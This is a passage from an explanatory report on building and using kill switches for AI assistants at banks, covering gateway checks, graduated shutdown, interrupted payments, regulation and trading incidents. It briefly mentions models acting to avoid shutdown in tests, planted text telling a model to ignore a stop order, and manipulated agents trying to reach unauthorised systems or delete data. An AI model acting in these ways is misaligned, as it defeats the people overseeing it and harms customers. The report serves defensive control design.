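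Finally, a log confirms that the stop worked. An entry reading "command sent" is poor evidence, and so is a short period with no actions. If the assistant were still fully running, with its actions arriving at random, the chance of seeing none for two minutes would be about 0.1%. But if only one forgotten copy were still running, handling a tenth of the work, the chance would be 51%. The bank should get a confirmation from each copy and send a harmless test action that the payment system ought to refuse. Otherwise, staff may declare the incident over while a copy is still paying the wrong people. They also need the log to find which payments need checking.

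### A check before every action

The bank can add a second layer of protection by making the assistant's software consult the switch each time it is about to act. The check belongs in a gateway, a piece of ordinary software between the agent and the bank's systems. In simplified form:

```
before_action(action):
    answer = ask_switch(action.type, action.channel, action.model)
             # wait one second at most

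    if answer == "allowed":
        carry_out(action, action.reference)
    else if answer == "needs approval":
        send_to_staff(action)
    else if answer == "stopped":
        hold(action)
    else:    # no answer: the switch service is unreachable
        if action.type == "card block" and action.confirmed_by_customer:
            carry_out(action, action.reference)
        else:
            hold(action)

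    write_log(action, answer)
```

The case that takes the most thought is when the system checks the kill switch and gets no answer. Engineers say the system "fails open" if it carries on and "fails closed" if it stops. Failing open keeps the service running, but it leaves the bank with no kill switch when something else has broken. An attacker could also disable the switch and then misuse the agent.

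Failing closed also delays legitimate actions. If the switch service is unreachable 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, the gateway would hold about 1,750 of them in that time. This seems acceptable for payments, because a delayed payment is usually easier to put right than a wrong one. But a customer whose card has been stolen loses money while waiting for a block. The pseudocode therefore lets a card block through if the customer has confirmed it on a screen that the assistant doesn't control, so a faulty assistant still can't block cards on its own.

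The bank can reduce the trade-off by letting the gateway reuse an "allowed" answer for, say, 30 seconds. The gateway then keeps working through brief network faults, but a real stop takes up to 30 seconds longer, and the AI system may take one or two more actions in that time.

Time can also pass between the check and the action. A payment that passes the check at 9:59 and then waits in a queue for ten minutes will leave after the stop. The payment system should therefore repeat the check immediately before it sends the money.

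### Keeping the control outside the model

The bank should put the controls that stop an assistant in the gateway, the store of credentials and the payment system, because these work the same way whatever the model produces. Telling the assistant to stop is less reliable, because a language model processes that instruction as text, along with everything else in the conversation. A faulty model may misread it, and an attacker may have planted text telling the model to ignore it. Some models have also acted to avoid shutdown in tests.

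The agent must also have no permission to change those controls. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to reach systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. If an agent had access to the bank's administration tools, a malicious message with instructions to tidy up could in principle lead it to delete the stop order, even if it had no aim of keeping itself running.

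A kill switch needs to be independent of the assistant's infrastructure as well as its model. A button that staff can reach only through the bank's usual login system is useless when that system is down. The bank needs a separate way to reach the switch and has to test it periodically.

### Stopping part of the system

A bank that can only turn everything off will hesitate to do it. A well-built switch offers several scopes:

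| Scope | What stops | What carries on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One action type | Payments and transfers by the assistant | Its answers and card blocks |
| One channel | The assistant in the app | The same assistant on the phone line, if the bank has one |
| One model | Every service that uses that model or version | Services that use other models |
| Everything | All the bank's AI systems | Staff and ordinary software |

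The bank has to prepare these scopes in advance, because the gateway can separate only what the software has labelled. If the log shows that "the assistant" made a payment but not which version of the model chose it, the bank cannot stop only the new version. The scope in the third row can also have unexpected effects. If the fraud team's tools use the same model as the assistant, turning the model off to prevent wrong payments could leave customers exposed to fraud.

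Graduated controls reduce the damage without shutting down the service. If 150 of the assistant's 200 hourly actions are payments and transfers, limiting these to 50 an hour would reduce wrong payments over half an hour from 75 to 25, though it would also delay correct ones after the fault ended. A limit on amounts would stop the costliest errors but let small payments through.

Requiring human approval for every payment would take staff away from customers who want a person, although it looks like the safest option. At one minute each, 150 approvals an hour would occupy two and a half of the 12 staff. The other nine and a half could handle 95 handoff requests an hour, but 100 arrive, so the queue would start to grow. If the bank required approval only for payments above €500, and 15 of the 150 were that large, approvals would take 15 minutes of staff time an hour.

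The bank could also make the assistant read-only, so that it answers questions but takes no action. This is probably the most useful intermediate setting for a payment fault. It would be the wrong choice if the assistant was giving false information about fees, because the answers themselves would be causing the harm.

### A payment caught halfway

Suppose a customer has told the assistant to pay €900 in rent, and someone presses the kill switch while the payment is in progress. The bank can complete the payment, hold it or try to reverse it, depending on how far the money has got.

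| State of the payment | Sensible default | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant has prepared it but not submitted it | Hold it and ask the customer to confirm | The customer thinks the rent is paid |
| The payment system has reserved the money but not sent it | Hold it for a check, then send it or release the money | The rent arrives late |
| The payment system has sent it, with no confirmation yet | Look up its status and do not send it again | The bank pays twice |
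| The recipient's bank has confirmed it | Leave it if correct, or ask for the money back if wrong | The recipient refuses or has spent it |

A bank can't be sure of reversing a payment. An instant payment in euros has to arrive within ten seconds, and after that the sending bank generally can't take the money back without asking for it. A recipient who was paid by mistake may be slow to respond. Holding a payment before it leaves is therefore much more useful than promising to reverse it afterwards.

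The defaults also depend on the fault. If the assistant has been sending money to the wrong accounts, the bank should hold every payment it can. If it has only been giving wrong answers about fees, completing the payments already in progress will probably do less harm than stopping them.

The third row is the difficult one because a missing confirmation can mean that the payment failed or that only the reply was lost. If the system tries again, it may pay the rent twice. The usual protection is a unique reference called an idempotency key. The bank creates it when the customer gives the instruction and attaches it to every attempt. If the payment system receives the same reference again, it returns the result of the first attempt and moves no more money.

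This works only if the reference is still available after the stop. The bank has to store it outside the assistant, and staff who take over must use it too. If an employee types the payment in afresh, it gets a new reference and could go through twice. A worried customer can cause the same problem by paying the rent by hand. To prevent that, the app should show the €900 as on hold and warn the customer if they enter the same amount and recipient again.

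The average number of payments in progress when someone presses the kill switch is the hourly rate multiplied by the time each payment takes. With 150 payments an hour at ten seconds each, the average is 0.4, so there will often be none. But if one payment in ten waits 20 minutes for a fraud check, that adds an average of five. Most of the interrupted payments are therefore likely to be those waiting for fraud checks, which are also the ones that most need a person to look at them.

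A kill switch can stop the assistant partway through a task that has several steps. For example, the assistant may move €900 from savings to the current account and be stopped before it pays the landlord, which leaves the rent unpaid and the money in the wrong account. The bank can prepare for this by recording an action that undoes each step, in this case a transfer back to savings. It should not rely on the assistant to carry out these corrections, because it has just turned the assistant off.

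### Thirty-five seconds

Published stopping times for AI systems are rare. The clearest is from an AI developer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind that figure, which connects all the work that runs models on the company's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system fails closed, so the models' output stops if Control Room itself goes down.

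The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so they exclude the time needed to notice a fault and make that decision. The figure covers OpenAI's research and does not show how fast the company could stop ChatGPT or a bank's assistant built on one of its models. Stopping output also does not recall a command that an agent has already sent to another system.

In the 35 seconds it takes to stop the assistant at the invented bank, about 19 new conversations start and about two account actions go through. If the fault had already run unnoticed for half an hour, it would have affected about 100 actions, and cutting the shutdown time to five seconds would prevent fewer than two. A bank that can already stop its assistant in under a minute would therefore gain more from noticing faults sooner. But a bank whose access keys stay valid for an hour, or whose shutdown misses scheduled jobs,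 still has a good deal to gain from technical improvements.

### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The duty applies as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Stopping in a "safe state" involves more than switching off the power. For a factory robot, it might mean that the arm stops moving without dropping what it is holding. For a credit model, it could mean that applications interrupted by the shutdown go to a loan officer instead of being automatically refused. The Act sets no maximum stopping time.

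The stop clause was due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. Scoring systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a bank with an old, stable model could go without a stop button for some time.

The Act classifies systems by purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. The list leaves out customer service, and its credit category exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Under the Act, most customer service chatbots therefore only have to tell people they are dealing with AI. A chatbot that also judged whether a customer could afford a loan would probably be high-risk for that function.

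Under this rule, the invented bank's loan model will need a stop button, but its assistant won't. Yet the assistant moves money 150 times an hour, while the loan model makes one decision at a time and the bank could pause it by leaving applications in a queue. The list makes sense as protection against unfair decisions, since a refused loan can change someone's life and a misdirected payment usually has a remedy. But it is a poor guide to which systems a bank may need to stop quickly.

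### Two older rules for traders

Financial regulators wrote rules for stopping automated systems well before chatbots could move money. Under Article 12 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets it stop one and leave the others running.

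A companion regulation, 2017/584, requires a second kill switch at the trading venue. The venue must be able to cancel a firm's orders when the firm asks because its own systems can't do so, or when the venue suspends the firm. The nearest equivalent for a bank's AI assistant would be a payment system that could refuse every instruction carrying the assistant's identity, even if the bank had lost control of its own software.

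The US rule focuses more on prevention. Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to a market. Their systems must block orders before they reach the market if the orders exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The rule does not mention a kill switch, but these limits work as automatic stops and would be useful for payments too. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, a broker whose trading software ran out of control in 2012.

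The SEC rule also requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception. A broker can't rely on a fast-trading customer to control its own trading, for much the same reason that a bank shouldn't rely on an AI model to stop itself.

Stopping an AI system is easier for a trading firm than for a bank with a chatbot, because each open order is a standard, numbered record at an exchange. The exchange can tell the firm whether the order is open, executed or cancelled. One message can cancel thousands of orders, and the firm doesn't need to explain the cancellations to counterparties. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so a firm can stop its software and still hold shares that are losing value.

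A conversation has no comparable record of what remains open. A customer may have half-finished an application, or may be about to close an account because of a wrong answer five minutes earlier. The bank can end the chat in a second, but it can't withdraw what the customer has already read. It then has to explain the interruption and find the customers who may have acted on bad information. The trading rules are a good model for stopping an agent's payments, but they give little help with its answers beyond the first minute of a shutdown.

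### Switches for a whole market

A firm's kill switch stops only its own system. If many trading agents react to the same news in the same way, they may together drive prices down even while each stays within its firm's limits. In her June speech, Breeden doubted that people could approve every agent's action. She also asked, as a question for research, whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England is testing simulation methods with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents' design could lead them to act as a herd.

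Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, went further in September, according to Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*.

Stock markets already have a version of a kill switch. On US exchanges, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes during most of the day, whether people or software are selling. The pause gives people time to find out what has happened. It works because share trading passes through a limited number of exchanges that can all stop together.

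A switch that stopped only the AI traders would be much harder to build. Exchanges would need a reliable label on every order that an AI agent had chosen, and a firm might describe its agent as an ordinary algorithm to avoid the halt. Removing all the agents at once could also make matters worse if they were doing much of the buying as well as the selling, because it would leave fewer buyers for everyone who still wanted to sell. Stopping all trading for a short time is cruder, but it avoids both problems.

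Customer service has no obvious equivalent, because banks' chatbots do not all pass through a single exchange. However, many banks may depend on the same few AI suppliers, so a supplier that shut down a model could affect many banks at once.

### The Financial Stability Board's menu

The FSB published its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on 10 June 2026, two weeks before the Reserve Bank of India released its draft. The report lists the kill switch among the common forms of human oversight, as a way for people "to halt or constrain AI operations". In the report, the term covers everything from complete shutdown, with algorithmic trading as the example, to controls that move a system step by step from autonomous to human operation.

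The consultation has more to offer on agents than the Indian draft. Several of its suggestions would make a kill switch work better:

- giving each agent its own documented identifier, so that the bank can find it and stop it alone;
- giving agents and sub-agents only the permissions that their task requires;
- using access systems that can withdraw permissions in real time;
- keeping a record of the tools an agent has used and the steps it has taken.

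For agents that handle customers' money, the FSB also suggests requiring human approval or dual authorisation (approval by two parties) for transactions above a certain value. A stricter option is to deny the agent direct access to payment systems, so a person has to execute each transaction. For everyday payments, this would bring back the problem of needing enough staff to approve every one.

The FSB calls its 12 practices a menu and encourages firms to adapt them to their size and risks. It issued the final version on 15 October. According to DIGIT, this version kept the practices voluntary and added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and suppliers.

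Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* sensibly objects to the menu format because a firm could treat strength in one practice as making up for weakness in another. The company argues that some gaps, such as an untested emergency stop or unrestricted access to customers' funds, should not be excused this way. It also points out that none of the consultation's case studies shows anyone using a kill switch, either in a test or in a real incident. A bank therefore can't learn from them how long a stop took or what kept running afterwards.

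Stephen T's response would fill part of that gap by having each firm set a target time from the decision to full deactivation and practise regularly, as firms already do for other disasters. It cites a 2026 survey by Wolters Kluwer, a business information company, in which 34% of 230 US banking professionals named kill-switch protocols as the area of AI risk for which their institution was least prepared. Only reporting AI failures to regulators scored higher, at 38%. The survey suggests that many of the people who might have to use a kill switch are not confident that it would work, though it doesn't show that a third of banks lack one, because it ranks worries against each other.

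A company can run a drill without turning off the live service. The invented bank could run a copy of the assistant with imaginary customers, start some payments, schedule others for midnight and press the button. The next morning, someone should check whether any of the midnight payments went out.

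## Deciding when to stop the system and who decides

A drill can show that the kill switch works. In a real incident, someone must first notice the fault and decide to use the switch, and those two steps usually take far longer than the shutdown.

### What a slow stop costs

The harm from a repeated fault is roughly

> harm = faulty actions per hour × loss per action × time to stop

where

> time to stop = detection + decision + propagation

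The detection phase lasts from the start of the fault until someone knows about it. The decision phase lasts from then until someone orders a stop, and the propagation phase lasts from that order until every part of the system has stopped.

Suppose the invented assistant takes 200 actions an hour and 3% of them go wrong. Each of these six errors costs $150 after the bank has recovered what it can, so the harm is $900 an hour. If the bank takes 4 hours to detect the fault, 45 minutes to decide what to do and 1 minute to stop the assistant, the total harm is about $4,290.

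| Change | Time to stop | Harm | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 h 46 min | $4,290 | |
| Propagation in 1 second instead of 1 minute | 4 h 45 min | $4,275 | $15 |
| Decision in 5 minutes instead of 45 | 4 h 6 min | $3,690 | $600 |
| Detection in 1 hour instead of 4 | 1 h 46 min | $1,590 | $2,700 |
| Faster detection and faster decision | 1 h 6 min | $990 | $3,300 |

Faster detection saves 180 times as much as a faster stop button, so the bank should spend its next dollar on alarms unless the button is much slower than the bank believes.

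On 12 June 2025, a policy change with unintended blank fields spread across Google's cloud service worldwide within seconds and made the software crash repeatedly, according to Google's incident report as quoted by Willison (2025). BTW Media's timeline shows that engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. The "red button" that bypassed the faulty check was ready only after about 25 minutes and took until about minute 40 to reach every region, so three-quarters of the delay came after the diagnosis. Google detected the fault quickly but still had to prepare its button, whereas most banks probably have a button ready but weaker detection.

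### When stopping is worth it

Whoever gets the alarm rarely knows whether it is real. A simple rule is to stop when

> probability that the alarm is real × hourly harm > hourly cost of stopping

At the hypothetical bank, a full stop costs $3,000 an hour, mostly because staff can take only 120 of the 2,000 conversations. The fault does $900 of harm an hour, so a full stop costs more than it saves, even if the bank is certain that the fault is real.

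Disabling only payments costs $200 an hour, because the assistant can still answer questions. If all six faulty actions are payments, this prevents all $900 of harm, so it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault is above 200 ÷ 900, or 22%. By this calculation, a bank that could only shut down the whole assistant would be right to leave it running. This is a strong reason to build graduated controls before they are needed.

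The answer depends on the size of the fault. If all 200 actions were going wrong, the harm would be $30,000 an hour, and even a full stop would be expected to save money if the probability of such a fault were above 10%. Disabling payments would still be cheaper if it worked, so the full stop is for faults that the bank can't confine or can't locate.

The rule also applies while staff investigate. Suppose they need 45 minutes to find out whether an alarm is real. Over that time, leaving payments on costs $675 if the fault is real, and pausing them costs $150 if it isn't. If there is a one-in-three chance that the fault is real, the expected cost is $225 for leaving payments on and $100 for pausing them. The bank should therefore pause payments before investigating, although the instinct in most offices is to investigate first.

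### Harms that the sum leaves out

Both formulas put everything into dollars per hour, which works tolerably well for misdirected payments and poorly for several other kinds of harm.

A comparison of the costs of stopping a system and leaving it running may miss discrimination. If a loan model starts rejecting applicants of one nationality more often, the bank loses little money and the customers may never find out. The bank also cannot treat breaking the law as just another cost. Under paragraph 25 of the RBI draft, a firm should not use any model that harms consumers, with no exception for cases where preventing the harm would cost more.

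The $150 is an average, and it would be the same for 100 losses of $150 as for 99 losses of $50 and one of $10,050. Some losses are also irreversible. The bank can refund the $10,050 later, but a customer who needed the money to complete a house purchase that afternoon may have lost the house. The sum also adds the customer's loss to the bank's cost of stopping as if the same person paid both.

A slow fault can do more harm in total than a fast one without justifying a shutdown. In an interview reported in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, called the worst case a "quiet disaster", in which a drifting model makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months. If such a model did $20 of harm an hour at the invented bank, it would do about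 $88,000 in six months, 20 times as much as the payment fault, but turning payments off would still cost more, at $200 an hour. The sensible response is to keep the model running while repairing or replacing it, unless its errors are discriminatory or unlawful.

Banks therefore need a short list of events that trigger a stop whatever the result of the calculation. Showing one customer another's account details would be an obvious candidate, as would strong evidence of unlawful discrimination.

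### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of a firm failing to stop its own software is that of Knight Capital, and it involved no AI. Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing system sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

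The router split customers' orders into smaller ones. It still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the old code, so if Power Peg was activated again, it would send orders indefinitely.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

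Between 8:01 and the market open at 9:30 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff. The e-mails named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth received orders with the reused marker and started Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning.

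Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building as soon as the market opened. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

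Knight's technology team then tried to find and fix the fault while the router kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Orders still arrived with the reused marker, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million. Among other failings, it found that the firm's technology staff lacked clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market".

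### What a switch could have changed

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it built up steadily, which is only a rough assumption, disconnecting the router ten minutes after the market opened would have prevented more than three-quarters of it. Under the decision rule, even a 2% chance of harm at over $600 million an hour would have justified a disconnection costing $10 million an hour.

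A switch would also have removed the need for a quick diagnosis. Knight's staff didn't need to know about Power Peg to disconnect the router, but their attempted repair relied on a wrong theory about the cause. Removing or restoring code during an incident is another change to a live system, so it should wait until the system has been stopped.

But a switch could not have reversed completed trades or made anyone read the 97 e-mails, which gave the firm an hour and a half to avoid the loss entirely. The cheapest remedy would have been to have a second technician check the eight servers before the e-mails were sent, which could have found the mistake.

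An automatic stop would have been better than a button. Knight already had one that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their losses passed a limit, but it had nothing similar for the router.

### Signals worth an alarm

In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Meghji asks banks whether they would know when to stop a system, and argues that most have no tripwires that define abnormal behaviour.

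One of the best signals is a mismatch between what the system did and what someone asked it to do. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would have shown that 212 incoming orders had generated millions of outgoing ones. The invented bank could compare the amount and recipient of each payment with those the customer confirmed on screen. With six faulty payments an hour, the first mismatch would appear after about ten minutes on average. Detecting the fault then would cut the harm from $4,290 to about $840, even if the decision to stop the system still took 45 minutes.

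This comparison misses cases where the assistant misled the customer into confirming the wrong thing. Complaints can reveal those, but the bank has to decide how many complaints justify an alarm. Suppose customers normally make one complaint an hour about payments, and the fault raises this to four because customers quickly notice half of the six errors. The table shows what happens if the software counts complaints each hour and automatically disables payments when they reach a threshold. It assumes that there is one real fault in 30 days, that complaints arrive at random, and that each false alarm takes half an hour to clear and costs $100.

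| Complaints needed in an hour | False alarms in 30 days | Average time to detect the fault | Chance that an alarm is real | Harm plus cost of false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 58 | 1.3 hours | 2% | $6,980 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.8 hours | 7% | $2,970 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.7 hours | 28% | $2,700 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 4.7 hours | 70% | $4,250 |

A threshold of five complaints costs the least, and is the lowest at which the chance that an alarm is real exceeds the 22% needed to justify turning off payments. Four complaints should prompt someone to investigate, but should not trigger an automatic stop. Staff who see 58 false alarms a month will also stop taking them seriously, a drawback of lower thresholds that the table omits. The assumption that complaints arrive at random is optimistic too, since a delayed salary run could produce 20 complaints in an hour with nothing wrong in the assistant.

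The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the source of the EU's kill-switch rule for trading firms, requires their monitoring systems to produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. That is a useful target for a bank's software, but it guarantees little unless people choose the right events to monitor and respond to the alerts.

### 711 warnings on a bank holiday

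On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm made a typing error that set off many alerts. No AI was involved, but the response shows how alarms fail. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure in the wrong box and created an order for $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave.

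A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override. Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of the order, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares gradually over the day.

Within seconds, the software had generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for them had handed over to another desk at 8:48, eight minutes before the order, because of scheduled leave. The covering desk, which usually monitored clients' orders, did not escalate the alerts and spent part of the next few minutes phoning colleagues to find out why European share prices were falling.

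Another team provided a second layer of monitoring, but its software filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later. The trader had already noticed a strange position at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10.

The firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes and lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

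One of the automatic controls was also out of date. It suspended trading in a share when the price moved by more than a set limit, which Citigroup had raised from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and didn't review again until after the incident. The FCA found that a hard limit on the total size of an order would have prevented the incident, and that Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. For AI agents, too, a limit that the system can't exceed is a much better safeguard than an alarm.

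### Named people with the power to stop it

At the invented bank, finding a manager who feels entitled to decide might take 40 of the 45 minutes of decision time. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that decisions left to a committee tend to stall when speed matters most. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks. They want each high-risk system to have a named owner, defined triggers and someone responsible for explaining any failure to the regulator. They add that a named owner has no real power over a vendor's system unless the contract grants it.

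The owner can't be the only person with the power to stop the system, since they won't always be available. They may also be reluctant to use it. A manager whose bonus depends on the assistant's success has a reason to wait for more evidence. The EU trading rules deal with this by requiring both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function that does not report to that trader to monitor it.

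It makes sense to let one person stop the system but require two to restart it. A mistaken stop that affects only payments costs the invented bank $200 an hour, while a mistaken restart brings back the whole fault. Under the same EU rules, a trading system that has repeated a strategy too many times must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Nobody should have to work out probabilities at three in the morning, so the bank can do the sums in advance and give staff a short table like this one:

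| Signal | Who may act | First action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four payment complaints in an hour | Duty manager | Check recent payments |
| Five payment complaints in an hour | The software, automatically | Disable payments and call the duty manager |
| A payment that doesn't match the customer's instruction | Duty manager or risk officer | Disable payments, then investigate |
| A customer sees another customer's details | Anyone on duty | Stop the assistant completely |

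Similarly, *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015) from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, suggests that firms should be able to disable an algorithm quickly, "with a minimal number of steps". The legal site Securities Lawyer 101 reproduces examination questions about any kill switches trading firms have and who is responsible for them. A bank supervisor could ask the same questions about a chatbot.

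### Nights and weekends

An assistant that runs overnight needs someone available throughout the night who can stop it. If the payment fault began at 8 in the evening and nobody noticed until 8 the next morning, the harm would rise from $4,290 to about $11,490, assuming payment volume stayed the same overnight. The assistant would probably handle fewer payments at night, but an alarm that relies on complaints would also work less well, because customers who are asleep don't complain.

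The bank could pay for a night shift, or let the software disable payments until staff can investigate in the morning. Disabling payments over a false alarm at 2 a.m. would cost at most $1,200 by 8 a.m., while leaving a real fault running would cost up to $5,400. The break-even probability is still 22%. The automatic option looks sensible for payments, provided that card blocks keep working.

Cover must also include people who understand what they are monitoring. At Citigroup, the covering desk was at work and could see the alerts, but it did not usually monitor internal orders. The European Commission requires trading firms to test their contact procedures periodically, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

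### Protecting staff who stop the system wrongly

If the bank follows its own rule, many stops will turn out to be unnecessary. When a real fault is 30% likely, pausing payments is the right decision, even though nothing will be wrong seven times out of ten. A manager who judges each stop by its outcome will conclude that the duty officer is usually mistaken.

The duty officer will notice the imbalance too. A needless stop annoys customers immediately and is easy to trace to the officer, while people will probably blame the software for a fault that runs too long. An officer worried about their career would wait until they were almost certain, which could easily take longer than the 45 minutes in the example.

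It helps if the bank promises in writing that nobody will face discipline or lose pay for stopping a system in good faith on the information they had. The promise should cover people who act on an honest suspicion as well as those who follow a listed trigger, because the list will never include every fault. It need not protect someone who repeatedly ignores the procedure or stops the system out of malice.

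Pay and targets matter at least as much as the promise. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) warns that rewarding staff for speed and volume, but not for the quality of their decisions, builds automation bias into their work. A team with an uptime target for the assistant has a similar problem, since each precautionary stop counts against the target. The bank could exclude such stops from the uptime figure.

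A well-chosen threshold keeps the cost of false stops low: with an alarm triggered by five complaints, the bank would have 2.6 a month, costing about $260 in total. If it had no false stops for a year, it should suspect that its alarms were too insensitive or its staff too reluctant to stop the system.

### Practising the decision

A technical test measures propagation time, the smallest part of the time to stop in the invented example. A useful drill must also test people. The bank could introduce a fault into a copy of the assistant without warning the duty team, and record separately when someone noticed the fault, when someone decided to stop the assistant and when its last action stopped.

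Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker that a kill switch not tested in production "isn't a control". That is a little strong, because a test on a good copy of the system can find many faults. But the live system may have a forgotten connection that the copy lacks. The invented bank could test its switch by disabling live payments for five minutes at a quiet time, which would cost about $17 at its usual rate. A full live stop at midday would be harder to justify.

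Some drills should start at an inconvenient time, such as a Sunday night when the owner is abroad. Others should give participants a plausible but wrong explanation of the fault, like the one Knight's staff had, to see whether they stop the system before trying to repair it. EU trading firms must review and test their continuity arrangements every year, and those arrangements must include a policy on when to use the kill switch.

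Banks can learn more from real incidents than from drills if they record them. Meghji recommends logging each time anyone overrides, slows or shuts down a model, and why. The log is useful only if someone looks for wider causes. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that desk's system but, as the SEC noted, didn't consider whether it could prevent erroneous orders from its other systems.

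### What 230 bankers said

The survey that Stephen T cited to the Financial Stability Board comes from the same Wolters Kluwer report. The question to the 230 US bankers in April 2026 was "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Of these bankers, 38% chose regulatory reporting, 34% chose kill-switch protocols, and the remaining 28% chose either compensating customers and putting things right for them or preparing for deliberate attacks.

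The survey doesn't support American Banker's headline that 72% of banks lack kill switches and failure reporting. American Banker got that number by adding the first two figures, but the 38% who chose regulatory reporting gave no answer about kill switches, and the 34% were only naming their bank's weakest area. The respondents were also individuals, so the percentages are shares of bankers, not of banks.

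Wolters Kluwer (2026) added to the confusion in its own press release by describing the 34% as respondents who said that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", although they weren't asked that.

The true share of banks without a kill switch could be higher or lower than 34%. To learn how many banks can stop their AI, a survey would have to ask whether they have a switch, when they last used or tested it, and how long the AI took to stop.

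Evidence from trading suggests that written rules don't settle the matter either. In August 2025 the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* assessed ten firms against the UK version of the EU trading rules. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most understood their obligations well but had weaknesses in areas including governance, testing and deployment. These specialist firms depend on controlling fast software and have had years to prepare, while most banks have much less experience of stopping an AI assistant.

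## Keeping the service running after the AI is switched off

The invented bank still gets 2,000 contacts an hour after someone switches off its assistant, but its 12 staff can serve only 120 of them, so the backlog grows by 1,880 an hour. How well a bank can serve customers without the assistant largely determines how much harm a full shutdown does, and so how willing anyone will be to order one.

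### The surge after a stop

The cheapest fallback is a set of fixed menus that show balances, block cards and give prewritten answers without AI. If the menus resolve 60% of contacts, 800 an hour still reach staff, and the backlog grows by 680 an hour. The table shows the backlog for a two-hour stop, on the assumption that no customer gives up waiting. Once the assistant is back, staff receive their usual 100 new requests an hour and use their remaining time to work through the backlog.

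| Fallback | Growth of the backlog per hour | Backlog after two hours | Time to clear it afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 staff only | 1,880 | 3,760 | 188 hours |
| 12 staff and fixed menus | 680 | 1,360 | 68 hours |
| The same, with 20 reserve staff | 480 | 960 | 4.4 hours |
| The same, with 68 reserve staff | None, on average | None | None |

Twenty reserve staff help modestly during the stop and far more afterwards. The regular team can handle only 20 extra requests an hour, so without help it would need nearly three days of round-the-clock work to clear the backlog from a two-hour stop. The bank should therefore keep the reserve staff on after it switches the assistant back on.

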